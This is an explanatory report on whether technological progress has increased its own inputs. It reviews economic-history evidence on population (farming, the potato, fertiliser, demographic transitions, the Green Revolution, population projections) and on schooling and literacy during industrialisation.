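# Has Technological Progress Expanded Its Own Inputs? The Historical Evidence on Population, Education, Leisure and Access to Recorded Knowledge

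## What does it mean to say that technology feeds its own progress?

Technological progress is growth in the stock of useful knowledge, meaning the recipes, designs, methods and scientific results that let people get more out of the same land, labour and materials. How much of this knowledge people find, by searching or by accident, plausibly depends on how many of them there are, what they have learned, how much time they can spare and which earlier discoveries they can look up. Technology may affect all four. A better plough feeds more people, and a printing press makes books cheaper. The claim that technology feeds its own progress means that inventions increase these inputs, and the larger inputs lead to further inventions.

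The claim that technology feeds its own progress goes back at least to the early nineteenth century, when the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued that the rate of progress depended on population, urbanization, life expectancy and boredom (Kenny, 2023, *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*). The economist Julian Simon made the best-known modern case in 1981, calling human talent the "ultimate resource". Forecasters who expect AI to speed up invention now often cite the same history as a precedent.

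### The argument and its two links

Jason Crawford's *Flywheels of progress* (Roots of Progress) describes progress as a set of overlapping feedback loops. Machine tools make better machine tools. Surplus wealth pays for research, which raises productivity and so increases the surplus. Science produces instruments that lead to more science, and a larger population includes more potential inventors. Crawford thinks progress, like a heavy flywheel, is hard to start and hard to stop. Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) makes the more general claim that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better methods for building the next, so the pace keeps rising.

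Kenny, an economist at the Center for Global Development, gives a more exact version in *Is The Rate of Global Progress at a Peak?* In the model, technology grows with population and education. Population matters most at first, because simple inventions need little learning. The stirrup took some knowledge of horses, leather and ironwork, whereas a Covid-19 vaccine took doctoral-level training in RNA, among other things. Education grows with technology, because advanced methods make learning more valuable. Population grows with output, because food and medicine keep more people alive, but rising incomes and the rising value of schooling lead parents to have fewer children and educate them longer. Even with this feedback, a poor, thinly populated world in the model goes through slow growth, then a rapid climb, then a slowdown as extra education adds less and the population ages. Kenny places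 the present near the top of that climb and expects progress to slow but not collapse.

The loop has two links, and each needs its own evidence. First, technology must increase the inputs to invention, which are people, schooling, free time and access to records. Second, those inputs must increase the rate of invention. If printing multiplied books but their readers invented no more than before, the first link held and the second failed. Schooling could also have produced inventors even though churches and governments built the schools for reasons unrelated to technology, in which case only the second link held.

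Crawford's own best example shows how hard the links are to isolate, because it involves too many obstacles to tell which ones held the technology back. In a later chapter on Roots of Progress, Crawford asks why nobody in the 1300s built a threshing machine, which breaks wheat kernels out of their husks. English royal documents mention the idea in 1636, working machines date from the late 1700s, and wide use came only in the mid-1800s. Some of the obstacles Crawford lists are shortages of the four inputs: farmers worked from dawn to dusk, skilled millwrights were rare, and craftsmen had almost nothing printed to learn from. But Crawford also lists soft wood, costly metal, rutted roads, a lack of investment capital and labourers who smashed machines.

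### Why the number of inventors matters

A carpenter can make a right angle by laying out a triangle with sides in the ratio 3:4:5. *The New Kaldor Facts* (Jones and Romer, 2010) points out that the carpenter's tape measure can be used on only one house at a time, while every building site in the world can use the 3–4–5 rule at once. Economists call the tape measure rival and the rule nonrival.

Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, explains why income per person depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person. A firm can double its output of computers by building a second, identical factory with identical staff, without inventing the computer again. One more computer makes one worker more productive, but the code for the first spreadsheet made any number of workers more productive.

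A larger population can make each person better off because everyone can use the same discovery. Suppose one person in a million makes a useful discovery each year. A world of ten million people gets ten discoveries a year, while a world of a hundred million gets a hundred, and each of its inhabitants can use all of them. If discoveries were used up like bread, the larger world would divide ten times as many among ten times as many people, and nobody would be better off.

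Extra people also share the same land and minerals, which lowers income per person. Jones and Romer judge that the gain from ideas has outweighed this loss in the long run, citing the growth of cities, trade and average income. Those trends are consistent with this judgment but don't test it. Ideas can also be unavailable even though they are nonrival. Patents and trade secrets keep people from using ideas they would otherwise use, and people can lose an idea altogether, as they did with the method for making Roman concrete.

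### The idea production function

Economists write the second link as an equation, the idea production function:

new ideas per year = θ · S^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of existing ideas. S is research effort, the total work that goes into finding new ones. θ (theta) is a constant that covers everything else that affects how productive research is, including institutions. Economists cannot count ideas directly, so they usually infer A from total factor productivity, the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not account for. An "idea" in this equation is therefore a unit of productivity rather than a patent or a scientific paper.

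The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the number of new ideas. If λ is 0.5, many researchers are pursuing the same discoveries, and doubling the effort produces only 1.41 times as many new ideas.

The exponent φ (phi) measures how the existing stock of ideas, A, affects the next discovery when research effort stays the same. If φ is above zero, old ideas make new ones easier to find, as the microscope did for biology. If φ is below zero, new ideas get harder to find because earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries. At zero the two effects cancel. Romer (1990) assumed the special case where φ equals 1, in which a fixed research effort raises A by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, that percentage falls over time, and the record of falling research productivity suggests that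 this is the case. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) explains that some economists use β, equal to 1 − φ, instead.

Three of the four inputs enter through S. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, measured research effort as the number of researchers weighted by their skill. Adding hours, and splitting the number of researchers into population and the share of it doing research, gives

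S = people × share doing research × skill × hours

Population growth raises the number of people, education raises skill, and leisure raises the hours a person can give to invention outside paid work. Education and leisure can also raise the share who try at all. Because the parts multiply, modest gains add up quickly. In this invented example each part rises by a fifth:

| Part of research effort | Before | After |
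|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Share who try to invent | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 in 1,000 |
| Skill (starting level = 1) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Hours a year for each | 500 | 600 |
| Research effort, in skill-adjusted hours | 500,000 | 1,036,800 |

Research effort slightly more than doubles. So do new ideas if λ is 1, but they rise by 44 percent if λ is 0.5. The example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a gain in one part can reduce another. In Jones's 2002 model, time in school comes out of working time, and in Kenny's, more education means fewer births.

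Access to records enters the equation through A, the stock of everything anyone has discovered. A clockmaker in a town without a library works with a small fraction of that stock. If φ is 0.5, doubling the fraction within reach raises the yield of the same effort by 41 percent. A negative φ for the whole economy is no evidence that libraries are useless, although the equation, taken literally, would then imply that better libraries reduce invention. The parameter φ combines the help inventors get from past knowledge with the using-up of easy discoveries, and access affects how much help they get.

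### The Malthusian economy

Suppose farmers find a way to raise harvests by a tenth. For a while everyone eats better, and more children are born and survive. But the amount of land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less food than the one before, and the population grows until income per person is back about where it started. Economists call this a Malthusian economy, after Thomas Malthus. Gains in output support a larger population, while average living standards stay near a fixed level. David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, describes most of human history this way, with new insights about wheat or sheep leading to larger populations.

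The effect on population can be very large. In Jones and Romer's version, the population that a given technology can support depends on land's share of output. Kremer's model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) joins this mechanism to the idea production function, and he considers one-third a generous estimate of land's share. At one-third, a technology that doubles what a fixed workforce can produce eventually supports eight times as many people.

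In a Malthusian economy, therefore, the first link is strong for population but probably weak for schooling and free time, which require some surplus per person. A small elite could still have had both. In Kenny's model, too, population grows first and education takes over later, as incomes begin to outpace population. If that is right, the four inputs mostly did not rise together, and multiplying their gains as if they were simultaneous overstates the combined gain in any one period.

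### Reading the evidence

In a Malthusian economy, technology can progress a great deal over many centuries while income per person stays flat, because the progress shows up in total population and total output instead. The distinction between totals and averages also matters for the inputs. S is a total, so a country whose average schooling stays the same while its population doubles has doubled its supply of educated people. Averages matter more for wellbeing, and a claim that technology "gave people more leisure" can be true of total hours but false of the typical person, or the reverse.

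A single rise in an input also has a different effect from continuing growth in it. Suppose λ is 1, φ is 0, and a stock of 1,000 ideas grows by 10 a year, or 1 percent. If the share of people doing research doubles once, the flow becomes 20 a year and growth jumps to 2 percent. Fifty years later the stock is 2,000 and the flow is still 20, so growth is back to 1 percent, though people are permanently better off than they would have been without the change. Three of the four parts of S can raise growth only temporarily in this way, because they have upper limits. The share of people doing research cannot pass 100 percent, and the time each spends on it cannot pass 24 hours a day. Skill is less clear-cut, but if it comes from years of schooling, the length of a life limits it too.

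The fading can take a very long time. In the 2021 paper, Jones modeled an economy that starts at 2 percent growth and has a long-run rate of 1 percent. Half the difference disappears after 14 years if φ is −2 and after 203 years if φ is 0.8. A one-time rise can therefore be mistaken for a permanent law across the whole industrial era. In the same paper's rough accounting for the United States since the 1950s, population growth accounts for only about 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of annual growth in income per person. Most of the rest came from rising schooling, a rising share of people in research and better use of talent, all of which have limits.

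Cause is also hard to establish, because technology and its inputs will rise together whether both links hold, only one does, or some third thing, such as better government, drives both. Comparing countries does not settle the question, because ideas cross borders. Kremer observes that Belgium is richer than Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, despite having far fewer people, since Belgians can use what the rest of the world invents. The more persuasive evidence comes from places that had no contact with one another, and from natural experiments, which are events that changed one group's circumstances and not another's for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study.

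### Why a loop need not accelerate

Suppose λ is still 1 and φ is still 0, and a 10 percent larger stock of ideas leads to 5 percent more research effort through population, schooling and other channels. Technology has then raised its own inputs, and the extra effort increases the flow of new ideas by 5 percent. But because the stock is 10 percent larger, its growth rate has fallen. The growth rate would hold steady if research effort also rose by 10 percent, and would increase only if effort rose by more.

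More generally, let η (eta) be the percentage rise in research effort that follows from a 1 percent rise in A. Growth accelerates if φ + λη is above 1, stays constant if it equals 1, and slows if it is below 1. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) similarly adds the direct effect of existing knowledge on new ideas to an indirect effect through output and research spending.

η is not a constant of nature. In the Malthusian example above, where doubling technology multiplied the population by eight, η is 3, enough to speed growth up even if φ is well below zero. Once richer parents choose smaller families, the population part of η shrinks and may turn negative. Roots of Progress concedes as much: Crawford suspects that the population loop now works against progress. Evidence of acceleration before 1800 therefore says little by itself about whether the loop accelerates anything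 today.

Even without a strong loop, growth can continue at a steady rate if research effort keeps rising for some outside reason. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses the ratio λ/(1 − φ) to calculate how much growth in A each percentage point of growth in research effort can sustain. If λ is 1 and φ is −2, the ratio is one-third, so research effort has to grow 3 percent a year to keep A growing at 1 percent.

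Machines that do research would raise η because technology would supply the researchers directly. But Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that automating research alone has an ambiguous effect on growth. Growth may accelerate if many automated researchers can usefully work in parallel, but it may stay bounded if other constraints on research persist.

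## Has technology increased the number of people?

For most of history, people lived close to the limit of what their land could feed, so a technology that raised harvests could also raise the number of people. Farming increased the population first, and new crops, synthetic fertiliser, sanitation and medicine later increased it further. Over the past two centuries, though, couples in one country after another have begun having fewer children as life became safer and richer. Technology probably contributed to this too, so its effect on population is harder to state for the present than for the distant past.

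### Farming

People began to give up hunting and gathering for farming as early as 10,000 years ago, in what archaeologists call the Neolithic Revolution. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) used the dates when different parts of the world took up farming to test whether better technology led to more people, richer people or both. According to them, nobody had yet tested this central part of the Malthusian account.

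Their model shows why the gains should lead to a larger population. Each adult spends a fixed share of income on raising children, and each surviving child costs a fixed amount. Suppose the share is a quarter and a child costs 5 sacks of grain. An adult who earns 20 sacks spends 5 on children and raises one. For simplicity, the model gives each child a single parent, so one child per adult keeps the population constant. If a better plough raises income to 22 sacks, adults spend 5.5 sacks on children and raise 1.1 each, so the next generation is 10 percent larger. As more workers crowd onto the same land, income falls back to 20 sacks and the population stops growing.

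In symbols, output is

Y = (T · X)^α · L^(1−α)

where T is the level of technology, X is land, L is the number of workers and α is land's share of output. If parents spend a share γ of income on children and a child costs ρ, long-run income per worker is ρ/γ. Technology does not appear in that expression at all. Long-run population, on the other hand, is proportional to T · X, so doubling T has the same effect as doubling the farmland, and the population doubles. The eightfold rise in Kremer's model came from doubling what a fixed workforce could produce, which takes a much larger change in T: at a land share of one-third, T itself has to rise eightfold.

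The model predicts that around 1500, for example, countries with better technology should have been more densely populated than others but no richer. This is hard to test because a dense population may itself produce more inventions, so a correlation between technology and density could come from density's effect on technology instead of technology's effect on density. Ashraf and Galor needed something that had raised a country's technology but that its later population could not have caused.

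They chose the number of years since most people within a country's present borders had taken up settled farming. Jared Diamond had argued in 1997 that an early start gave societies a lasting advantage, because farmers could feed people who did not grow food, and some of those people developed writing, science and metalworking. The data fit his argument. Across 143 countries, 1 percent more years of farming went with a 0.37 percent higher score for communications technology in the year 1000, 0.38 percent for transport and 0.07 percent for industry. The scores are crude; the transport score, for example, records only whether a culture had pack animals, vehicles as well, or neither.

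Places that farmed early might also have differed in some other way that made them crowded later. So Ashraf and Galor repeated the test, this time predicting when farming began in each region from the number of wild plant and animal species there that people could domesticate. Regions with many such species started sooner through luck. By 1500, domesticated crops and animals had spread far beyond their places of origin, so the original number of species should have affected population only through the head start it gave.

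| Comparison | Rise in population density in 1500 for 1 percent more years of farming |
|---|---|
| 147 countries, adjusting only for continent | 0.83 percent |
| The same countries, also adjusting for land quality, latitude and access to water | 1.09 percent |
| 96 countries with data on wild species, same adjustments | 1.39 percent |
| The same 96 countries, with the farming date predicted from wild species | 2.08 percent |

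By the lowest of these estimates, an average country that had started farming 500 years earlier would have had about half a person more per square kilometre in 1500, when the average density was about six. The highest estimate has a wide margin of error. It may exceed the others because errors in the farming dates make the plain comparison understate the effect, or because wild species helped later populations in some way that the method does not account for.

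Ashraf and Galor found that neither an earlier start to farming nor better land had a statistically detectable effect on income per person in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. The estimates were about a tenth the size of those for population density. Changes over time showed the same contrast, so permanent features of a country can't explain it. Where technology had advanced more between 1000 BCE and 1 CE, population density rose more over the next thousand years, while income hardly responded.

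The evidence on income is weaker than the evidence on density. Too few countries have early income figures for the test with wild species, and a modest effect can easily go undetected in a small sample. The income figures are also reconstructions by the economic historian Angus Maddison. If he had filled the gaps by assuming that people before 1500 lived near subsistence, the finding would be circular. Maddison denied doing so, and the result holds up in several checks that Ashraf and Galor designed to address this concern. But the first link depends only on the density result, which comes from many more countries and a better design.

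The test cannot show which technologies increased population, because years of farming are a proxy not only for ploughs and irrigation but also for cities, writing and organised states.

### New crops

The potato allows a narrower test because it reached the Old World at a roughly known time and grew well in some places and badly in others. Spanish ships brought it from South America in the sixteenth century, and European farmers began to plant it widely around 1700. An acre of potatoes gave about three times as many calories as an acre of wheat, barley or oats.

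The economists Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian measured the potato's effect in their 2011 paper *The Potato's Contribution to Population and Urbanization*. They compared countries with a lot of land suited to potatoes with countries that had little, before and after the crop's adoption. If populations had always grown faster in countries with more potato land, the difference would have been visible before 1700. A difference that appeared only afterwards suggests that the potato caused it, provided that nothing else began to favour the same land at the same time. To reduce that risk, they adjusted for how well the land suited other staple crops and for several features of geography.

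By Nunn and Qian's most conservative estimate, the potato accounts for about a quarter of the growth in both the Old World's population and the share of its people living in cities between 1700 and 1900. They also found that French soldiers from villages well suited to potatoes grew up about half an inch taller once the crop had arrived. So some of the gain went into better nutrition, at least for a while, rather than into a larger population.

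### Synthetic fertiliser

Crops need nitrogen in a form their roots can absorb, and before the twentieth century farmers got most of it from manure, plants such as beans and clover, and a few mineral deposits. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. Carl Bosch turned the reaction into an industrial process, and the first factory opened in 1913.

Vaclav Smil estimated in *Enriching the Earth* (2001) that about 40 percent of the people then alive depended on ammonia synthesis for their food. *How a Century of Ammonia Synthesis Changed the World*, a 2008 article by Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues, put the share at 48 percent. It also calculated that a hectare of farmland supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008, and attributed most of the increase to synthetic nitrogen.

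These calculations compare the actual food supply with what farmers could grow without synthetic nitrogen, and convert the difference into people. They show that today's population could not eat as it does without synthetic nitrogen. They do not show that fertiliser caused half of humanity to exist, though the numbers are often quoted that way. Without the process, people would presumably have eaten less meat and ploughed more land, and some of the research that went into fertiliser would have gone into other ways of raising yields. The calculations also don't explain why people had the number of children they did. Nunn and Qian estimate how population responded when the technology they studied arrived, but this report has no comparable estimate for fertiliser.

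### Sanitation and medicine

Technology can also increase the population by keeping people alive. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, traced when death rates began to fall around the world, building on earlier work that covered 186 countries and more than 250 years. For each country, they fitted a line that stays flat, slopes down and then goes flat again, and dated the two bends. They did the same for birth rates, without assuming which rate fell first.

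In every period, death rates began to decline from about the same level, between 30 and 34 deaths a year per thousand people, but countries' incomes at that point differed. Typical income per person, in 2011 dollars, was about $1,900 in countries where the decline began before 1870 and about $984 where it began between 1960 and 1990. The decline also became much faster, taking about 150 years in the earliest group and a little over 40 in the latest.

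Poor countries reached lower death rates at half the income of the countries where death rates fell first, so some means of preventing deaths must have become cheaper or better. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner point to vaccines, sanitation, medical knowledge and public health practices that spread from abroad. Their dates fit this explanation but do not distinguish the effects of vaccines, sanitation and better diets. Medicine is a less obvious cause of the early declines. In Great Britain, the fitted line for the death rate starts to fall in 1793, long before doctors knew that germs cause disease.

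Falling death rates made populations grow much faster. A country with 45 births and 31 deaths per thousand people grows by 1.4 percent a year. If deaths fall to 10 while births stay at 45, it grows by 3.5 percent a year and doubles in 20 years. World population growth peaked above 2 percent a year in the early 1960s, after centuries in which high birth rates and high death rates had roughly cancelled out.

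Dividing this growth between medicine and food makes little sense, because each increased the other's effect on population. Vaccinated children still needed food to survive, and fertiliser would have fed far fewer people if half of them had died young. Separate estimates of the two effects can therefore easily add up to more than the total growth.

### The demographic transition

Growth of 2 percent did not last, because birth rates fell as well. In what demographers call the demographic transition, death rates fall first, the population grows quickly while births stay high, and then births fall and growth slows. In Great Britain the birth rate began to fall in 1884, about 90 years after the death rate. In Denmark the death rate began to fall in 1834 and the birth rate in 1886. Brazil's birth rate did not begin to fall until 1956, and Ethiopia's not until 1994.

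| When the decline began | Typical income when deaths began to fall | Typical income when births began to fall | Average length of completed birth declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1870 | $1,900 | $1,760 | More than 150 years |
| 1870–1900 | $1,702 | $2,923 | 90 years |
| 1900–1930 | $1,510 | $1,910 | 85 years |
| 1930–1960 | $1,492 | $2,871 | 50 years |
| 1960–1990 | $984 | $2,844 | 35 years |
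| After 1990 | No estimate | $1,371 | About 10 years |

The figures come from Fernández-Villaverde and Guner. The last entry exaggerates the recent speed because it includes only declines that began after 1990 and have already ended, which must have been fast. But the slope, which can also be measured for unfinished declines, shows the same trend. Even among countries with similar incomes and starting birth rates, declines that started later were faster.

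Until 1990, birth rates seem to have started falling only once a country reached a certain level of development, while death rates began falling at lower and lower levels. Medicine could reach a poor country decades before whatever makes parents choose small families, and in the meantime the population multiplied. After 1990, birth rates began to fall in much poorer countries than before.

### Why parents had fewer children

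In the Malthusian model, the number of surviving children per adult is γ · y/ρ, where γ is the share of income that parents devote to children, y is income, and ρ is the cost of a child. If γ and ρ stay constant, higher income means more children. If income doubles but the cost of a child triples, with γ unchanged, the number of children falls by a third. Several of the competing explanations for the fall in births can be stated as reasons why ρ rose or γ fell.

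One explanation, which Kenny's model also uses, is that technology raises the returns to schooling, so parents have fewer children and educate them longer. Economists call this the trade-off between the quantity and quality of children. Oded Galor and David Weil built it into a 2000 model in which technological progress first enlarges the population and later shrinks families. If they are right, the reversal is an effect of technology. The explanation fits less well in countries where births began to fall after 1990 at an income of about $1,400. It could still apply there if imported technology had raised the value of schooling ahead of income, but we can't tell from average income alone whether it had.

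Women's wages have a similar effect. Women still do most of the work of raising children, and the better the job a woman can get, the more she gives up by leaving it. Births should therefore fall first and furthest among educated women with good job prospects, as they often did in the past. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, find that the recent decline is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women.

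Lower child mortality is the simplest explanation for falling birth rates. Parents who want three grown children need five or six births if many children die, and three if almost none do. But lower mortality does not explain why parents would raise fewer children to adulthood, and the number who reach adulthood determines the size of the next generation. It can therefore explain how a burst of population growth ends, but not how a population starts to shrink.

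Contraception is itself a technology, but a large decline in births was possible without modern methods. The birth rate in Great Britain fell from 1884 to 1939, and the contraceptive pill came into use only around 1960. The case that contraception mattered is stronger for later declines. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner cite work by Tiloka de Silva and Silvana Tenreyro arguing that family planning programmes and changing ideas about the right family size were central to the declines in developing countries after the 1960s. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) also raises the possibility that birth control, with a delay, helps explain why the component of fertility common across countries has been falling since 1978. It adds that contraception has been harder to get in practice than simple accounts suggest.

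None of the four explains why birth rates in neighbouring countries tend to start falling at around the same time. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner estimated the chance that a country's birth rate would start to fall in a given year. Income alone gave a poor fit, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding the number of countries where the decline had already begun raised the score to 0.36. When they separated those countries by distance and language, only the ones close in both respects made a clear difference, while those close in just one had almost no measurable influence.

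They interpret this as imitation, with people learning from others like them that small families are possible and respectable. That may well be right, but neighbours with similar languages also get schools, clinics and radio at around the same time, and any of these could produce the same pattern. The economist Claudia Goldin has a different cultural explanation for the countries where fertility is now lowest. Their economies grew very fast in the 1960s and 1970s after long stagnation, while beliefs and traditions changed more slowly, and the resulting conflicts between generations and between men and women brought births down sharply.

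Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi conclude that no single factor can explain every fertility decline, or even one decline from beginning to end, so technology's share of the responsibility is uncertain. Technology would be nearly the whole cause if the declines were mainly due to the value of schooling and modern contraception, and a more distant cause if they were mainly due to changing norms.

### High-yield crops in poor countries

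The clearest evidence that technology went from speeding up population growth to slowing it also comes from food. From the mid-1960s, plant breeders released varieties of wheat and rice, and later of other crops, that gave much larger harvests. The spread of these varieties is known as the Green Revolution. By Malthusian reasoning, it should have sped up population growth, as the potato had.

Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender tested this in their 2021 paper *Two Blades of Grass*. Breeders improved some crops years before others, and soil and climate largely determine which crops a country grows. Countries suited to wheat or rice therefore benefited early, for reasons that had little to do with their policies or population. The economists estimated the effects of the new varieties by comparing countries that benefited at different times and to different degrees.

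"Two Blades of Grass: The Impact of the Green Revolution" found that high-yielding crop varieties raised yields by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010, raised incomes and lowered population growth. It estimates that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per person in the developing world would have been 17 percent lower in 2010, and the population would have been 223 million larger. Better harvests probably also saved lives, in which case births must have fallen by more than deaths did.

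The new varieties were bred to make good use of fertiliser, and nearly half of humanity is estimated to depend on synthetic nitrogen. Better crops could still have made the population smaller, because the two results describe different changes. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender consider a ten-year delay in which poor countries would have been poorer for longer and families would have stayed large, with enough food to go round. The fertiliser estimates are for a world that loses a large part of its food supply. Where the next harvest doesn't limit family size, a modest improvement in farming can lower population growth, even though removing the technology completely would still cause a famine.

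The evidence on the potato is consistent with the evidence on the Green Revolution. Between 1700 and 1900, most people in the Old World lived in places where birth rates had not yet begun to fall, and more food mostly led to population growth. By 1965, more food could instead lead to higher incomes, more schooling and smaller families.

### How many more people there will be

About 8.3 billion people were alive in July 2026, according to Al-Shorouk's *On World Population Day* (2026). Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* reports that more than two-thirds of them live in countries where fertility is below the replacement rate, the number of children per woman that keeps a population constant in the long run. The usual figure is 2.1, but it is nearer 2.2 for the world as a whole because more girls in poor countries die before they can have children.

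Population can keep rising for decades after fertility drops below that level, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. This momentum, as demographers call it, is the main reason the United Nations' 2024 revision projects growth until the 2080s, to a peak of about 10.3 billion. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) still gave that as the UN figure in July.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect population to peak much sooner and lower, at about 9 billion around 2056, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They think world fertility is probably below replacement already, whereas the UN's central projection has it falling below replacement about two decades from now. To see where fertility is heading, they split its changes since 1950 in 236 countries and territories into a part common to all of them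 and a trend specific to each. Of the specific trends, 219 are downward and none is levelling off.

Which projection proves more accurate depends mostly on births in the next few years, and births so far favour the lower one. Aris reports that 37 countries with recent data recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. The UN's 2024 revision was also lower than its 2022 revision. Fertility has kept falling even where it was already low. According to the figures that Fernández-Villaverde and Guner use, it fell between 2010 and 2023 from 1.69 to 1.00 births per woman in China, from 1.23 to 0.72 in South Korea and from 1.86 to 1.28 in Finland. Still, extrapolating population trends over decades has a poor record. A 1960 forecast, for example, had the population approaching infinity in November 2026.

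Forecasters have no accepted explanation that would let them predict where the decline in fertility will stop. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanization, among others, and judged that none accounts for the pattern. They conjecture that the cause is "modernity itself". In their account, a society of large organisations and formal credentials discourages couples from having a third child and makes it easier to have none. Because couples cannot have a fraction of a child, small changes in circumstances can shift average fertility a lot, and nothing in an economy pushes it back up to replacement. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound, as women who postponed births have them later, but say that AI or a change in the make-up of the population could alter this.

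Projections vary widely after the population peak. In the central scenario of a study described in IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman, and population peaks around 2080 and falls to about 4.2 billion by 2300. Across all the study's scenarios, the population in 2300 ranges from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, show that any stable size the world population eventually reaches depends on when fertility starts to rise back towards replacement. If it never does, the world will have had more than 2 billion people for about 400 years, and four-fifths of all the births that will ever happen have already taken place.

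### The first link for population

Technology increased the number of people while they lived under Malthusian conditions, and for some time afterwards as medicine cut death rates faster than birth rates fell. The evidence for this is good because it comes from two very different study designs, one based on the origins of farming and the other on the arrival of the potato. For the last half-century, the best single study finds that advances in crop technology reduced population in developing countries. The population part of η, the response of research effort to technology, was therefore large and positive for most of history and is now probably small or negative.

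Medicine remains a partial exception. If the number of births stays the same, a rise in life expectancy from 85 to 95 years eventually makes the population 12 percent larger. But each gain in lifespan produces only a one-time increase in population, and the added years come at ages when few people now do research.

The two projections also give rough limits on how much population growth can still contribute. The UN's projected peak is 24 percent above the 2026 population, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's is only 8 percent above it. Average growth until each peak would be between 0.2 and 0.4 percent a year, compared with more than 2 percent in the early 1960s. Larger increases in research effort will have to come from the share of people who do research, their skill and their time.

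## Has technology increased education?

People in industrial countries now spend far longer in school than their ancestors did, and almost all of them learn to read. Education and technology advanced over roughly the same centuries, but technology was only one cause of the rise in education. New machines and crops made schooling more valuable in some places and drew children out of school in others. Churches and governments also opened schools, for reasons that often had little to do with industry.

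### Literacy before surveys

For periods before surveys asked about literacy, historians estimate it by counting how many people could sign their names when they married. This measure is crude. Schools usually taught reading before writing, so some people could read but not sign, while others could sign but write little else. Signatures also reflect schooling from a generation earlier. Most people who married in England in 1841, for instance, were born between 1806 and 1816.

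France has one of the longer records, which Franck and Galor (2017), in *Technology-Skill Complementarity in the Early Phase of Industrialization*, put together from marriage and army records:

| Years | Group | Share counted as literate |
|---|---|---|
| 1686–1690 | Grooms who signed | 25.9 percent |
| 1786–1790 | Grooms who signed | 42 percent |
| 1816–1820 | Grooms who signed | 50.6 percent |
| 1838 | Conscripts aged 20 who could read and write | 54.3 percent |
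| 1881 | Conscripts aged 20 who could read and write | 84.8 percent |

French literacy rose by about 1.6 percentage points a decade in the century before the Revolution, and by about 7 points a decade between 1838 and 1881. The faster rise came as steam power spread, but it also followed an 1833 law that reshaped schooling. The slower, earlier rise owed more to religion. Protestants wanted believers to read scripture for themselves, and Catholic orders responded by opening schools.

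Schooling fell in England as it became the first country to industrialise. The economic historian Alexandra de Pleijt used literacy rates, numbers of schools and enrolment figures to estimate the total years of schooling in the English population from 1300 to 1900. Her estimates, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Did schooling drive the Industrial Revolution?* (2015), show a strong decline between about 1750 and 1830. If technology reliably increased schooling, the increase should be easiest to see in England during these decades.

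### Why technology could raise or lower schooling

Technology can increase education by raising the pay of educated workers, by making families rich enough to do without their children's wages, or by making teaching cheaper. It can also reduce education by giving children better-paid work.

A technology that raises wages can make schooling more or less valuable, depending on whose wages it raises. Suppose a 16-year-old can earn $100 a week now, or study for three more years and then earn $130. At 50 working weeks a year, studying costs $15,000 in lost wages and brings in an extra $1,500 a year, so it pays for itself in ten years, ignoring interest. If a new technology raises the graduate's wage to $160 and leaves the other wage unchanged, studying pays for itself in five years, and more teenagers should stay in school. If instead a new factory pays $120 to anyone and graduates still earn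 $130, the lost wages rise to $18,000, the gain falls to $500 a year, and studying takes 36 years to pay for itself.

### Steam engines in England

*Human Capital Formation During the First Industrial Revolution*, by De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf, tests whether steam engines changed the skills of the people living near them. Skilled or well-schooled counties might have been quicker to buy engines, so a plain comparison of counties would not show whether steam had changed skills. The paper instead predicts each county's number of engines per person from the share of its land covered by rock of the Carboniferous age, which contains coal. Engines burned coal, which was expensive to move, and the share of land covered by this rock accounts for 46 percent of the variation in steam use between counties. The rock formed more than 300 million years ago, and its share of a county's land had no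 clear relation to how many schools, apprentices or people the county had around 1700.

They measured work skills using the occupations of more than 2.6 million fathers, recorded in baptism registers from 1813 to 1820. They sorted about 1,700 job titles into four levels: unskilled (such as labourers), lower-skilled (weavers), medium-skilled (carpenters) and highly skilled (engineers).

Steam engines raised skills at work but reduced schooling. If a county with no engines had acquired as many per person as the West Riding of Yorkshire, an early industrial centre, the share of unskilled men would have fallen by 13 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent. But the number of primary schools per person would have fallen by 64 percent. Men's literacy did not clearly change, but women's fell, widening the gap between them by 11 percentage points from an average of 18. In the industrial west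 of central England, only about a third of women could sign their names.

Part of the gain in skill depends on how jobs are classified. De Pleijt and her co-authors think that steam mostly moved men from farm work into factories, and their scheme counts a farm labourer who became a weaver as moving up a level even if the new job took little learning. A comparison of counties also can't distinguish men who learned a trade in Lancashire from men who arrived there already knowing one. The result is more convincing for the smaller group of engineers, wrights and machine makers, the people one would expect to improve machines. Counties with more steam engines also had more of these workers.

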